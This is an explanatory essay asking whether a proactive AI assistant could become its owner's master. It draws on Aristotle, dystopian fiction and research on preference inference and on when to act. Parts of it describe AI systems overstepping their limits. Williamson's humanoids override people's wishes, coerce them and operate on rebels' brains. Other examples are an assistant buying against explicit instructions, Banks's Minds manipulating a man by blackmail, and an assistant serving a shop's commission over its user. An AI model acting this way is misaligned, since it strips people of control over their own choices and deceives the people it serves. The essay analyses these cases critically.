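# Would a computer that anticipates and satisfies our desires become our master?

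## What would make a computer a servant, and what would make it a master?

In the fourth century BC, Aristotle imagined in *The Politics* instruments that would do their own work, "obeying or anticipating the will of others" in Benjamin Jowett's translation. Shuttles would weave and plectrums would play the lyre with no hand guiding them, so master craftsmen would need no assistants and masters would need no slaves. Software companies now sell assistants that partly fit this description. They work across a person's apps and start on tasks before the person asks. People have long worried that a machine that learns what they want and supplies it unasked may end up deciding for them, although they built it to serve. Whether that could happen depends a good deal on what "servant" and "master" mean.

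Aristotle mentions self-moving tools as part of a defence of slavery, not as a forecast. He classes the slave as a living instrument, alongside lifeless ones such as a ship's rudder. Scholars can read the self-moving tools as a plain absurdity or as something craftsmen might one day make. *Did the Greeks Believe in Their Robots?*, a journal article on ancient automata, argues that he thought them possible, partly because Athenian comedy had already staged the idea. In a fifth-century play by Crates, the furniture comes when its owner calls.

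Crates's furniture only obeys commands, while some of Aristotle's tools act without being called. In modern assistants, anticipation means predicting what a person will want and preparing or supplying it before the person asks. Aristotle describes something like this as an alternative to obedience, but translators have made him sound closer to the modern idea than he was. Jowett writes "the will of others" and W. Ellis's version of Aristotle's *Politics* has "a preconception of its master's will", but the Greek has no word for will at that point. H. Rackham's rendering, which the blog post *Robots and Unemployment* (2015) prints beside the original, is "by seeing what to do in advance". The tool may foresee only its next job. Bobzien (2011), in *Afterword to The Philosophy of Aristotle*, warned against this kind of reading, in which people replace what Aristotle wrote with what they expect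 him to have written. Similarly, a kitchen machine needs only a sensor to notice that the milk has run out, but it needs a model of a person to work out that they are about to give up milk.

A few pages earlier in the same book, Aristotle claims that whoever can foresee with the mind is by nature a master, and whoever can only carry out the work with the body is by nature a slave. Joe Sachs's translation of Aristotle's *Politics* calls the power to foresee by thinking "naturally mastering". A tool that sees ahead would therefore have a little of the quality on which Aristotle rests the right to rule. He could reply that his verb for the tools means perceiving beforehand, not thinking ahead, and that his own example of a living instrument is the lookout on a ship, who sees what is coming while the pilot steers. But he also compares the tools to the statues of Daedalus, which in Plato's *Meno*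 run away like slaves unless someone ties them down. One can reject the theory of natural slavery, as everyone should, and still find some appeal in the link between foreseeing and ruling.

### A grocery assistant and its ladder of initiative

Take a household assistant that orders groceries, answers messages and books travel. It is a proactive assistant, meaning software that starts actions for a user without a request for each one. How much it starts is a matter of degree, and the range looks like a ladder:

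- It answers requests. The person asks for coffee and the assistant orders it.
- It suggests. It points out that the coffee will run out on Thursday, and does no more.
- It acts after approval. It fills the basket and pays once the person has said yes.
- It acts unasked. The coffee arrives, and the person learns of the order from the receipt.
- It acts against instructions. The person has told it to stop buying coffee, and coffee arrives.

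Some products on sale in late 2026 fall in the middle of this range. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, sells personal agents called dots, and its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (December 2026) promises that they "find ways to help before you ask". In one of its examples, a dot notices, without being asked, that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less. It checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a way for agents to pay that requires a security check for every purchase. Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026) reported that users review the items and the total, choose the card and approve with a face or fingerprint scan, but that the goal is for the agents to have more control eventually. A single assistant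 can therefore fall at several points in the range, depending on the task.

Engineers have drawn up scales of this kind for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea vehicles. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) sorted agents by the user's role, which ranges from operator, who directs the work throughout, through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer, who only watches. They call the quality that increases along this scale autonomy, and define it as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement. "Initiative" is a safer word, because the subject also needs the older meaning of "autonomy", a person's government of their own life by their own reasons.

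Feng and colleagues also argue that initiative is a design decision, separate from capability. Developers can make a very capable agent ask before every step or let a weak one run all night unattended. If that is right, better prediction does not by itself give an assistant more initiative. A developer has to grant it in the design, or a user in the settings.

The scale measures how far the user takes part in the work, so it has no level for acting against instructions. If an owner forbids an assistant to buy coffee and it buys some anyway, the owner has taken part and the assistant has disobeyed.

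### Four senses of "master"

A servant, roughly, is whatever acts for another's ends and under another's direction. By that standard an assistant that acts unasked can still be a servant, as a good butler is. "Master" gives more trouble, because people use the word for several relations that need not occur together. Aristotle's own sense, the ownership of one human being by another, drops out at once, since no assistant owns its user. Four others remain, each with a test for the grocery assistant:

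- Command: it decides and the person complies. When the two disagree about the shopping, does the person give way?
- Domination: it could interfere and nobody could stop it. If it began blocking orders tomorrow, would the person, or anyone acting for them, be powerless to make it stop?
- Dependence: the person cannot manage without it. If it went dead tonight, would the household be unable to shop or travel?
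- Control of ends: it determines what the person wants. Does the person want these groceries only because the assistant has been at work on their tastes?

A yes makes the assistant a master in that one sense. The answers can differ, and some of the mixed cases are quite ordinary.

A master can depend on a servant and still be in command, as in Aristotle's household. The master, Aristotle writes, need only know how to order what the slave must know how to execute, and masters who can afford it leave the house to a steward and take up philosophy or politics. Such a master might be unable to get his own dinner, but he still gives the orders. This reliance is central to Hegel's story of the lord and the bondsman. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, launched the company's personal agents, called dots, he compared delegating to one with delegating to "a chief of staff", a modern equivalent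 of the steward, according to CBS News in *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* (2026). But people can come to rely on much simpler assistants. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of how researchers define and measure such systems, people risk over-reliance even at Level 1, the lowest level of initiative, so an assistant that never does anything unasked can still leave its owner unable to plan a week's meals.

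A computer can also command people without dominating them. Someone who cooks whatever her assistant puts on the weekly menu complies with its decisions, but it does not dominate her if she can delete the assistant in a minute and lose nothing. This may not be mastery at all, since people follow recipes in the same way. It looks more like mastery the more she would lose by refusing.

Suppose the assistant holds the only working passwords to the bank, the shop and the front door, and has only ever used them as its owner wished. She gives orders and it carries them out. It does not command her, but if it stopped following her wishes, she would have no recourse. This is domination, the relation at the centre of Philip Pettit's theory of freedom, and it exists even if the assistant never interferes with her.

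If a company can change its assistant's behaviour overnight with an update, the uncontrolled power may belong to the company, which exercises it through the machine. *Did the Greeks Believe in Their Robots?* describes a similar outcome in the history of ancient automata. When Greek craftsmen finally learned to build self-moving figures, the figures were used for royal display. One was a statue that stood up and poured milk in a procession under Ptolemy II. The article concludes that machines that might have freed people as common property became new tools of subjection once a few people owned them.

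A computer can control what its owner wants even at the lowest level of autonomy. If she asks her assistant for something nice for supper, it has to list some dish first, and after a year she may have come to like what it usually lists first, even though she gave every order herself.

These relations are logically distinct, but one can lead to another. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* tells users that they choose what the assistant may do on its own and can pause it at any time. That is the right kind of answer to the test for domination, but the ability to pause the assistant is less useful to someone who can no longer get through the week without it.

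### Desire, decision and three kinds of wish

To judge whether an assistant controls what a person wants or merely serves it, we need to distinguish desires, decisions and the will, which everyday talk runs together. A desire is a pull towards something. A person has many desires at once, they conflict, and most never lead to action. A decision settles what to do. It may follow the strongest desire or go against it, and it leaves the person with an intention. The will, in the plain sense, is the capacity to make decisions and carry them through. Philosophers dispute the details of all three, but these rough distinctions are enough to show where an assistant can have an influence.

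A computer can have good evidence about a person's desires from what they have bought, said and looked at, and it can predict how they will decide. But it cannot find in the data a decision they have not yet made. Ordering based on a prediction alone is pre-emption, because the computer acts on what it expects the person to want before they have formed or expressed a decision. This need not reduce the person's autonomy, which concerns how they live as a whole and not only what they buy. Someone may have excellent reasons for never thinking about groceries again, but the computer would still be basing each order on a forecast rather than on the person's choice about that order.

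An assistant that tries to give people what they want has to aim at their stated, predicted or idealised wishes. A stated wish is what a person says they want. A predicted wish is what a system infers from data that the person wants or will want. An idealised wish is what the person would want if they were better informed or more reflective.

A person's stated, predicted and idealised wishes often agree. But suppose a woman has told her assistant to buy only decaffeinated coffee from now on, because she sleeps badly. In each of the six weeks since, she has added a bag of ordinary coffee to the order by hand. Her doctor has also explained, in a message she hasn't opened, that drinking either kind of coffee with her breakfast iron tablets makes it harder to absorb the iron. Her stated wish is for decaf, her predicted wish is for ordinary coffee, and her idealised wish, on the most obvious guess,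 is for neither, and perhaps for orange juice.

An assistant that only makes suggestions can mention all of this and wait, but one that acts unasked has to choose. Sending the juice or the ordinary coffee would be an override, meaning that the assistant acts against her stated wish in order to serve some other wish. Pointing out the doctor's message and then ordering the decaf as instructed would be deference, because the assistant leaves the decision to her even though it has its own estimate of the best choice.

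The wishes also differ in how they can be checked. She can confirm what she said, and next week's order will show whether the prediction was right. Nothing she does will quite settle what her idealised wish is, because the better-informed woman is imaginary and there is more than one version of her. One version switches to juice, while another keeps the coffee and moves the tablets to the evening.

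### Mastery without aims

Nothing so far requires the assistant to want anything. Aristotle would have thought this a serious gap, because he held that someone is a master because of his character, not because of what he knows, and a grocery program may have no character in his sense. Feng and colleagues acknowledge a related doubt, that artificial agents cannot form true intentions, and they avoid it by using "intention" broadly, to mean whatever sets an action going.

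A machine can stand in most of the four relations to us without having desires of its own. People depend on the electricity supply, which has no aims. To control someone's ends, a machine only needs to affect what they want, and a program that ranks products by expected sales can do that without wanting anything. Command requires a little more, because somebody must treat the machine's outputs as settling the matter. A nurse whose shifts are set by a scheduling program works on Sunday when it assigns her to, even though the program has no desires.

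It is unclear whether an assistant without aims can dominate its owner. A village below a river that may flood is vulnerable to the river, but the river is not its master, and such an assistant can seem similar. Unlike a river, though, an assistant responds to what its owner does, opening some options and closing others, and a company with aims of its own usually provides it.

"Servant" is also a word borrowed from human relationships. The New Atlantis' *We Must Steward, Not Subjugate Nor Worship AI* rejects any comparison between a human slave and a robot tool, but accepts one between their owners, because commanding lifelike machines may damage the person who commands them. Bhorat (2023), in *Digital Despotism and Aristotle on the Despotic Master–Slave Relation*, also starts from the human side, but from the position of the ruled. Using Aristotle's slave as his measure, he describes digital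 despotism as a syndrome of overlapping risks, in which automated data processing dispossesses people in what they are and in how they think. On an approach like his, a person could have a master even if nobody holds that role, because what matters is the condition people end up in. Some will object that this stretches the word "master" too far.

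## What do the dystopian stories warn of?

Fiction writers have imagined machines as our masters for about 150 years. Their stories can serve as thought experiments because each writer decides what the machine does for people and then works out the consequences. In the best-known stories, people accept a service because it is good, and at some point it starts to govern them without any conquest. The stories differ on where that point lies and what would have to be true for anyone to reach it.

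### Service that people cannot give up

In *Erewhon* (1872), Samuel Butler imagined a country that has outlawed machinery. A treatise called "The Book of the Machines" had frightened its people, and after a civil war they destroyed every invention of the previous 271 years. The traveller who tells the story gets into trouble for carrying a watch. The treatise grew out of a newspaper article, "Darwin among the Machines", which Butler wrote in New Zealand and published under the name Cellarius.

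The treatise, written by an Erewhonian professor, applies Darwin's theory to engines and clocks. People keep the better machines and scrap the worse ones, so machines improve much faster than any animal has. Machines cannot breed without human help, but red clover cannot breed without the bumblebee, and nobody concludes that clover has no means of reproduction. The machines never have to want power. People adopt each improvement because it is useful, and more and more of them spend their days tending machines. The professor estimates that if people lost all their tools, clothes and knowledge of mechanics at once, they would be extinct in six weeks.

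On this account, machines go from serving people to ruling them by steps too small for anyone to notice, which is why the professor wants to destroy them early. He thinks the machines would treat people kindly because they would still need human labour, but he cannot bear the thought of his own species coming second.

His argument treats needing something as being subject to it, and Butler himself supplied a reply. He wrote a second newspaper article that, he recalled in a later preface, looked at machines from a different point of view. He also used it in the novel, where another Erewhonian writer describes machines as extra limbs, so that a spade is a longer forearm. Someone who cannot manage without her arm is not its slave. The same is true of the grocery assistant if it follows its owner as an arm does, but an assistant that a company can change overnight is not much like an arm.

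E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909) took the dependence much further. Its people are completely helpless, even though the Machine hardly anticipates their desires at all. They live alone in identical underground rooms, with buttons for food, clothing, hot baths and literature. The Machine mostly answers requests, so nearly all of this belongs on the lowest rung of the ladder of initiative. It does a few small things unasked, such as raising the floor of a room to lift a dropped book. When a passenger boarding an air-ship drops his copy of the Machine's handbook on a gangway that has no such floor, he feels the muscles of his arm and leaves the book there, and another passenger treads on its pages.

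"We created the Machine, to do our will," says Kuno, the rebellious son of the main character, Vashti, but he adds that people can no longer make it do so. He has reason to think this, because when he climbed to the surface without a permit, the Mending Apparatus, which carries out the Machine's repairs, closed the hole behind him, caught him and dragged him back underground. In the years that follow, the authorities abolish respirators, the masks that let people with permits visit the surface, and almost everyone accepts the change because so few wanted to go. That looks like the decisive step, because people can no longer leave, even for a while, if the service gets worse. Nor could anyone fix it, because each year the people who serve the Machine know their own duties better and their neighbours' duties less, until nobody understands the whole.

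The problems get worse. Gasping sighs appear in the music and the bathwater begins to stink. People complain and then get used to it, and Vashti comes to hear the sighs as part of the melody. But when the beds stop arriving, people cannot get used to going without sleep, and the committee has to admit the Mending Apparatus itself needs mending. In the end everything stops, and the people die in their rooms and tunnels.

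Comfort alone does not make the society in Forster's story feeble. Its authorities also kill babies who look likely to grow strong, decide who may have children, and punish disobedience by putting people out into air that kills them. Forster also assumes that a single system supplies everything and has no rival. If a grocery assistant fails, its owner can still walk to the shop, at least while there are shops that serve walk-in customers. Forster supposes that people who are served lose their skills, but finding out whether they do requires measurement.

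### Wants made to fit the supply

Vashti adjusts her tastes after the service declines. In *Brave New World* (1932), Aldous Huxley imagined a World State that shapes people's tastes in advance. It grows embryos in bottles, sorts them into castes and trains each caste to like the life that awaits it. In one scene, nurses let low-caste babies crawl towards books and flowers and then terrify them with sirens and electric shocks. The state wants them to dislike flowers because enjoying nature creates no work for factories. It teaches them to hate the countryside but to love country sports, which require elaborate equipment and a journey.

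Once the state has done this, giving people what they want is easy. Mustapha Mond, one of the ten Controllers who run the world, boasts that people get what they want and "never want what they can't get". The state has little trouble predicting wishes that it instilled. Asking the citizens whether they are satisfied would reveal very little, because nearly all of them would say yes, and most would be telling the truth. John, who claims the right to be unhappy, is an outsider who grew up on a reservation with a volume of Shakespeare.

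The Controllers' training seems to differ from ordinary upbringing in its purpose. Parents also train their children to like things, but they ordinarily do so for the child's sake and expect the child to revise some of those tastes later. The Controllers choose people's tastes for the sake of stability and sales, and they lock away the old books that might give anyone a reason to revise them.

Machines matter less in Huxley's *Brave New World* than in Forster's story. People rule, and the bottles, the loudspeakers and the drug soma are their tools. They take control of each person before that person is old enough to have wishes anyone could serve. Huxley gives the state complete control over upbringing, but even then it doesn't fully succeed. People still need soma to relieve their misery, and the state sends its misfits to islands. A computer grocery assistant serves someone whose tastes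 have formed over forty years, so it has much less power to change them. But the company that sells it might be content with a much smaller change.

### Protection that outranks obedience

The robots in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (Astounding Science Fiction, July 1947) are closer to modern proactive assistants. Small black "humanoids" arrive in a town under the motto "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". They know the name of Underhill, who sells an older, clumsier kind of robot, because they have read the business cards in his case. When he gets home, one of them opens the kitchen door for him and comes to take his hat, but he holds on to it.

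At first the humanoids formally ask for consent. They offer a free trial, ask people to sign over their property in exchange for service, and invite Underhill to consult his lawyer. Within a day, though, refusing has become very hard. One of his salesmen has quit because a humanoid told him he no longer had to work, the bank will not lend Underhill any more money, and the trucking company that delivers his stock has already signed itself over. When he says that he would rather take care of himself, a humanoid tells him that their motto, the Prime Directive, makes this impossible.

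Then Underhill drives through a stop light, and the officer who overtakes him turns out to be a humanoid helping the police. Instead of punishing him, it explains that driving is too dangerous for human beings and that humanoids will soon drive every car. It says nobody will need a police force once every person is "completely supervised". Later the humanoids put kitchen knives out of reach and fit doors that people cannot open for themselves. They forbid anything dangerous, exciting or new, according to the Kirkus review of *The Humanoids*, a volume that includes the story and a later novel. Troynovant's *Perfect Servants*, an essay on fictional robots, describes how the humanoids operate on the brains of people who find this frustrating, removing the impulse to rebel and even the memory of having rebelled. At the end Underhill assures a humanoid that he is perfectly happy, because he is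 afraid of what it will do if he is not.

The humanoids go from serving people to ruling them when two parts of their motto conflict. They can both obey people and guard them from harm as long as people ask only for what is safe. When people ask for something unsafe, the humanoids stop obeying. They override people's actual wishes across a whole planet in favour of an idealised wish, because they assume that people who saw the dangers clearly would want to be safe.

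Ranking the duties more clearly would not obviously have helped. Troynovant compares the motto with Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which do rank them and also put preventing harm before obeying orders. A robot that put obedience first would carry out a murderer's instructions. People could still do a good deal freely if "harm" meant only injuries like broken bones, but almost nothing if it included every disappointment.

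Williamson also assumes that one central brain on a distant planet controls every humanoid, that it never sleeps or forgets, and that nobody can amend its directive. Even the humanoids' inventor fails to stop them. The story is frightening in large part because they are never malicious. Williamson later connected the story with his early childhood on an isolated ranch, where adults protected him so closely that he felt trapped, but he could not hate them because he loved them.

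### A wish granted wrongly and a wish granted too well

The humanoids' inventor wanted to prevent wars, but he ended up with a world in which nobody may use a bread knife. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), warned of such results from *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) onwards. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) retells a story by W. W. Jacobs in which a man wishes on a monkey's paw for £200. An official from the factory where his son works then tells him that the machinery has killed the son and that the company is sending £200 as consolation. Wiener also warned that if engineers program a bottle factory for maximum output, its owner may go bankrupt with a stock of bottles that nobody will buy.

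In these cases the instruction leaves out something the person cares about, and the person finds out too late. Wiener thought that fast machines made this more likely, because people might not understand what a machine was doing until it had finished. An off switch is of little use if they do not know when to press it. Wiener compared them to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because he cannot feel where his limbs are.

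In these stories a machine grants the wrong wish, but the worry about anticipation is that it may grant the right wish too well. If a woman tells a literal-minded assistant never to let her run out of coffee and forty kilos arrive, she sees the mistake and complains. If the assistant always keeps the right coffee in the cupboard, and chooses her dinners, holidays and replies to friends just as reliably, she may never have anything to complain about. Fixing the literal-mindedness can even make this second problem worse. The obvious fix is a machine that learns what people mean as well as what they say, and the better it does this, the more they can leave to it.

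Forster and Huxley wrote about people who get what they want. Vashti gets what she presses a button for, at least until the Machine starts to fail, and Huxley's citizens get what they have learned to want. Williamson's story is partly like "The Monkey's Paw", where wishes are granted in harmful ways. The humanoids' directive to "guard men from harm" leaves out nearly everything else that people value, and a better directive might have spared Underhill a good deal. Because the humanoids serve badly in this important respect, the story is weaker evidence against a perfect servant than it first appears.

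Wiener also wrote that slaveholders want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." He supposed that a clever Greek philosopher who belonged to a duller Roman must often have controlled his master's actions instead of obeying his wishes. This is a guess about ancient households, and the philosopher had aims of his own, which a machine may lack. Wiener was also answering people who had laughed at Butler. They assumed that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, and so must always remain under its makers' control. Wiener pointed to draughts programs that learned to beat their programmers after ten to twenty hours of practice.

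In *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), Norbert Wiener wrote that the future would be an ever harder struggle against the limits of human intelligence, "not a comfortable hammock" where robot slaves wait on us (reprinted in The Marginalian, 2019).

### Living well among better minds

In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which run from *Consider Phlebas* (1987) to *The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012), people enjoy a life of leisure. Enormously intelligent machines called Minds run the ships and artificial worlds where they live, and nobody needs money or has to work. People play games, give parties, fall in love, make art and take up dangerous sports. In *Look to Windward* (2000), some climb mountains although they could fly to the top, and may find a party of people on the summit who flew there. A composer in the same book asks whether a Mind could write music like his and learns that it could, but he still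 finishes his symphony.

The Minds are at least as capable as Williamson's humanoids, but they interfere far less. They let people risk their lives or leave the Culture, as a large faction does when the Culture votes to go to war. A Mind could read people's thoughts, but a strong custom forbids it, and in *Excession* (1996) the other ships shun one that does it and give it an obscene nickname. A Mind that follows this custom is less able to anticipate people's desires, because it has to infer them from what people say and do, or ask.

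Banks gave the arrangement flaws. In *The Player of Games* (1988), machines use blackmail to manoeuvre a champion game-player into a mission against a cruel empire, and he never learns the whole truth about it. The hero of *Consider Phlebas* fights for the Culture's enemies because he thinks its people have given themselves over to machines. Banks also assumes practically unlimited resources, and Minds that remain kind although no human could force them to. He shows in detail how people might live under such Minds, but says much less about how anyone could make sure that Minds turn out kind.

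Even so, Banks's novels suggest that a life among superior servants need not be empty. His mountaineers find climbing worth doing, and it makes little difference to them that a machine could do it better. Readers of the dystopias could easily conclude otherwise, because Vashti's people decay and Underhill has nothing left to do.

### What a story can establish

Of the four senses of mastery, Butler's treatise and Forster's story illustrate dependence. In Butler the dependence is mutual, since the machines need people to build and feed them. Forster's Machine does the most damage when it stops, which suggests that its giving orders is not the main trouble. Huxley's novel is about control of ends, although the controllers are human. Williamson's humanoids are masters in the sense of command, because when they and Underhill disagree, he gives way. Their power over him is also a clear case of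 domination, but they interfere so constantly that it is hard to separate the power from its use. The Culture is the friendliest of these worlds, but it raises the question of domination most sharply because there the two are easier to separate. The Minds mostly let people be, though they could take over any citizen's life tomorrow and no citizen could stop them.

A story can show that certain conditions are compatible, which is enough to refute a claim of impossibility, such as the claim that nobody could lose their freedom to a machine built only to serve. It can also separate things that usually occur together, as Huxley did with contentment and freedom, and let readers find out which they care about.

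Fiction cannot show how likely these outcomes are. The author chooses the assumptions and the ending, and Williamson admitted that a writer may pick the least probable event simply because it is unexpected. Few readers would buy a novel about an assistant that works well for thirty years, so the stories people read are a biased sample. Readers' horror at Underhill's folded hands is good evidence of what they value, but very little evidence of what machines will do.

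## How does a computer anticipate what someone wants and decide to act?

Williamson's humanoids learn Underhill's name from the business cards in his case, but the story never explains how they work out anything else about him. A real assistant collects signals, infers what the person might want, estimates how likely that guess is to be right, and then acts, asks or stays silent. In the newest products, one language model may do most of this in a single pass. Separating the steps is still useful because misreading a message is a different fault from reading it correctly and acting too soon.

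### From signals to a wish

The household assistant can reorder coffee from its own records alone. If its owner has bought a bag every twelve days for a year, it needs to do little more than count the days. Other purchases need more evidence. A calendar entry may suggest that she needs food for six on Saturday, and her phone's location may show that she is in another city and can't take in a delivery. Messages are the richest source, because people tell each other what they want and why. Older software could pick dates and keywords out of a message, but a language model can read "Priya's coming and she's off dairy again" and work out that the household needs oat milk.

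Companies have therefore built assistants that can read a lot of information about their users. Muse, an agent made by Facebook's parent company Meta, can connect to a person's email, calendar and health information, according to *Meta launches Muse AI assistant* (Albergotti, 2026). Social Media Today reported that it also draws on Facebook and Instagram profiles. In its launch statement, Meta (2026) promised that Muse can act on details a person has mentioned only once. This is useful if the detail is a friend's nut allergy, but less useful if it is a passing remark about learning the cello.

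Even a large collection of data has gaps. If the owner starts buying milk with cash at the corner shop, her assistant's records will look the same as if she had given up milk.

When people haven't said what they want, the assistant has to infer it from what they do. Economists call this revealed preference. If someone buys tea when coffee was available at the same price, they probably prefer tea. The inference is reasonable when the person knew about both options and paid for the one they chose. Clicks are weaker evidence of what people want because they are free, and people often click to find out what something is, before they can know whether they want it. People also click by accident or on behalf of somebody else.

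People also tend to click on whatever is at the top. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) tracked students' eyes while they searched Google for the answers to set questions. For some of the students, the researchers secretly swapped the first two results. Those students still clicked more often on whichever link was in first place, so a program that treated every click as a preference would have been partly measuring the effect of its own page layout. A missing click is ambiguous too, since the person may never have seen the item.

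One click should count for little, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the assistant starts with a 5% probability that its owner wants oat milk in this week's order, and then she clicks on a picture of a carton. The chance of her clicking was 60% if she wanted oat milk and 20% if she didn't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies the odds by the ratio of those two figures, which is 3. The odds go from 1:19 to 3:19, a probability of about 14%. She then messages a friend that she is trying to give up dairy. If people who want oat milk are 30 times as likely to write this as people who don't, the odds become 90:19 and the probability about 83%.

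The message affected the estimate more than the click did because she stated her reasons in it. The calculation treats the click and the message as independent evidence. If the same newspaper article about dairy farms prompted both, and she will have forgotten it by Friday, 83% is too high.

A deeper difficulty is that the same behaviour can fit different accounts of what someone wants, and more data of the same kind won't show which is right. The woman who told her assistant to buy only decaf, then added ordinary coffee by hand six weeks running, could equally be someone who wants ordinary coffee and chooses well or someone who wants to sleep and chooses badly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, proved more generally that behaviour alone cannot determine both what someone wants and how reliably they pursue it,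 even with a preference for simple explanations. The assistant can ask her what she wants. Otherwise it needs a further assumption about how people make mistakes, which its designers have to supply, whether or not they notice doing so.

### Acting, asking and staying silent

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, set out a rule for choosing what to do with an uncertain guess. He had worked on LookOut, a program that read a user's email. When a message seemed to propose a meeting, LookOut could open the calendar and start filling in the appointment, offer to do so, or do nothing.

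Under the rule, the program picks the option with the highest expected value. If p is the probability that the person wants the action, an option's expected value is p times its value when they do, plus (1 − p) times its value when they don't.

Suppose that ordering the oat milk is worth 1 if the owner wants it and −3 if she doesn't, because she then has to return it or pour it away. Asking her is worth 0.7 if she wants it, a little less than simply having it arrive, and −0.2 if she doesn't, for the bother. Silence is worth 0. The units are arbitrary, since only comparisons between the options matter. The three values are:

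- Acting: p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3
- Asking: 0.7p − 0.2(1 − p) = 0.9p − 0.2
- Silence: 0

Asking is better than silence when 0.9p exceeds 0.2, which happens when p is above about 22%. Acting is better than asking when 4p − 3 exceeds 0.9p − 0.2, which happens when p is above about 90%. The assistant should therefore say nothing after the click, when p is 14%, and ask after the message, when p is 83%.

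Now give the owner an undo button that returns unwanted milk with one tap, so that a wrong order costs 0.5 instead of 3. Acting is then worth 1.5p − 0.5, which overtakes asking at exactly 0.50. On the same evidence the assistant stops asking about the oat milk and buys it. Other changes move the boundaries in other ways:

| Situation | Asks from | Acts from |
|---|---|---|
| Original values | 0.22 | 0.90 |
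| An undo button cuts the cost of a wrong action to 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| The owner is busy, so asking is worth only 0.5 or −0.4 | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| Silence costs 2 if she did want the action | 0.07 | 0.90 |

Making actions easier to undo therefore leads the assistant to act unasked more often and make more mistakes. Under the original values, it acts only when it has at least a 90% chance of being right. With the undo button, it will act at 60%, where acting is worth 0.40 and asking 0.34, so it accepts a 40% chance of being wrong for a gain of 0.06. If these numbers are accurate, the owner still benefits on average. But an undo button helps only if she notices the mistake, and someone who has stopped reading her receipts may not. Some actions also can't be undone, such as sending a message that turns down a wedding invitation.

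The assistant asks a busy owner fewer questions because it ignores more of its weaker guesses and acts on more of its stronger ones without checking. This is a problem for designers who hope to keep people in charge with approval prompts, because under this rule the assistant is least likely to ask the people who find prompts most tiresome. The last row covers cases such as a bill due tonight, which the assistant should mention even if there is only a 7% chance that the owner has forgotten it.

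Horvitz's rule can be used with anyone's values, so what the assistant does depends on whose values it is given. A shop that earns a commission might count unwanted milk as a sale as long as the customer keeps it, so an assistant with the shop's values would act earlier than one with the customer's, even though both follow the same rule. She would have trouble telling from any single order whose values the assistant was using. Even an assistant with her values has a reason to ask her only while it is unsure of her answer. "The Off-Switch Game" later applied this idea to whether a machine should let people turn it off.

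### The right moment

How much a question bothers someone also depends on when the computer asks it. A question about milk that is a small nuisance at breakfast would be a large one during a job interview. Horvitz's LookOut partly allowed for this by waiting longer to offer help when a message was long, so that people had time to read it.

In *When Should the Agent Speak?*, a survey of always-on assistants such as those in smart glasses, An writes that two groups of researchers have since studied such timing without combining their results. Between 1999 and 2017, the first group developed careful measures of the downsides of interrupting someone, but programs at the time could do little with them. The second group, which built proactive agents in 2024–2026, has capable programs but has rediscovered these downsides only in part. Some builders count false alarms, for instance, while others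 count mental effort, social awkwardness or computing time. An organises both groups' work around the rule that an agent should intervene only if the expected benefit of acting exceeds the expected downsides of interrupting.

An argues that the hard part is finding out whether an intervention was right. A health app can do this by deciding at random whether to suggest a walk and then counting the steps the person takes in the next half hour. Repeating this many times reveals when a suggestion works. There is no equivalent of the step count for judging whether an assistant picked a good time to mention the milk, so developers have no agreed measure to train it against. An proposes a benchmark with an explicit penalty for interruptions and tested its scoring on 131.5 hours of labels. The scores distinguished between different timing policies, but they may not match what people would say about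 being interrupted.

*Proactive Systems in HCI and AI* (Zargham, Ferguson and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar gap in how researchers evaluate proactive systems. They often use standard usability and trust questionnaires that were validated only on software that waits for instructions. These questionnaires don't measure whether people felt they had consented to an action they never requested.

### How well can a model predict one person?

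The decision rule needs reasonably accurate probabilities. If an assistant is 95% confident about wishes that people actually have only 70% of the time, it will act when it should ask, even if its values are sensible.

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is one of the most detailed tests of how well AI can predict individuals. An AI interviewed each of 1,052 Americans about their lives for roughly two hours. The researchers then gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer survey questions as that person would. On the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire about attitudes and behaviour, the model chose the person's actual answer about 69% of the time.

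When participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers only about 81% of the time, so the model was about 85% as accurate at predicting their answers as they were at repeating them. Models given only a person's demographic details scored about 71% on the same scale, so the interviews helped. The model was worse at predicting what people did in games where they divided money or decided whether to trust a stranger with it.

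A second project, *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*, had more discouraging results. Peng, Toubia and colleagues (2025) built language-model "twins" of people from their answers to a very long set of questions, then compared each twin with the real person in 19 new studies. The twins gave the right response about 75% of the time, but so did generic characters based on demographics alone. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' was only about 0.2, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

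A high score can easily accompany a low correlation. If eight people in ten prefer coffee, a program that predicts coffee for everyone will be right 80% of the time, but it can't identify the tea drinkers. This hardly matters for a shop deciding what to stock, but a personal assistant that made the same prediction would give a tea drinker the wrong drink every morning. The detailed personal information did produce a higher correlation than demographics could, so the twins captured something about individuals. They did worse on political questions, and they were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate views. An assistant with the same weakness would anticipate some customers' wants better than others'.

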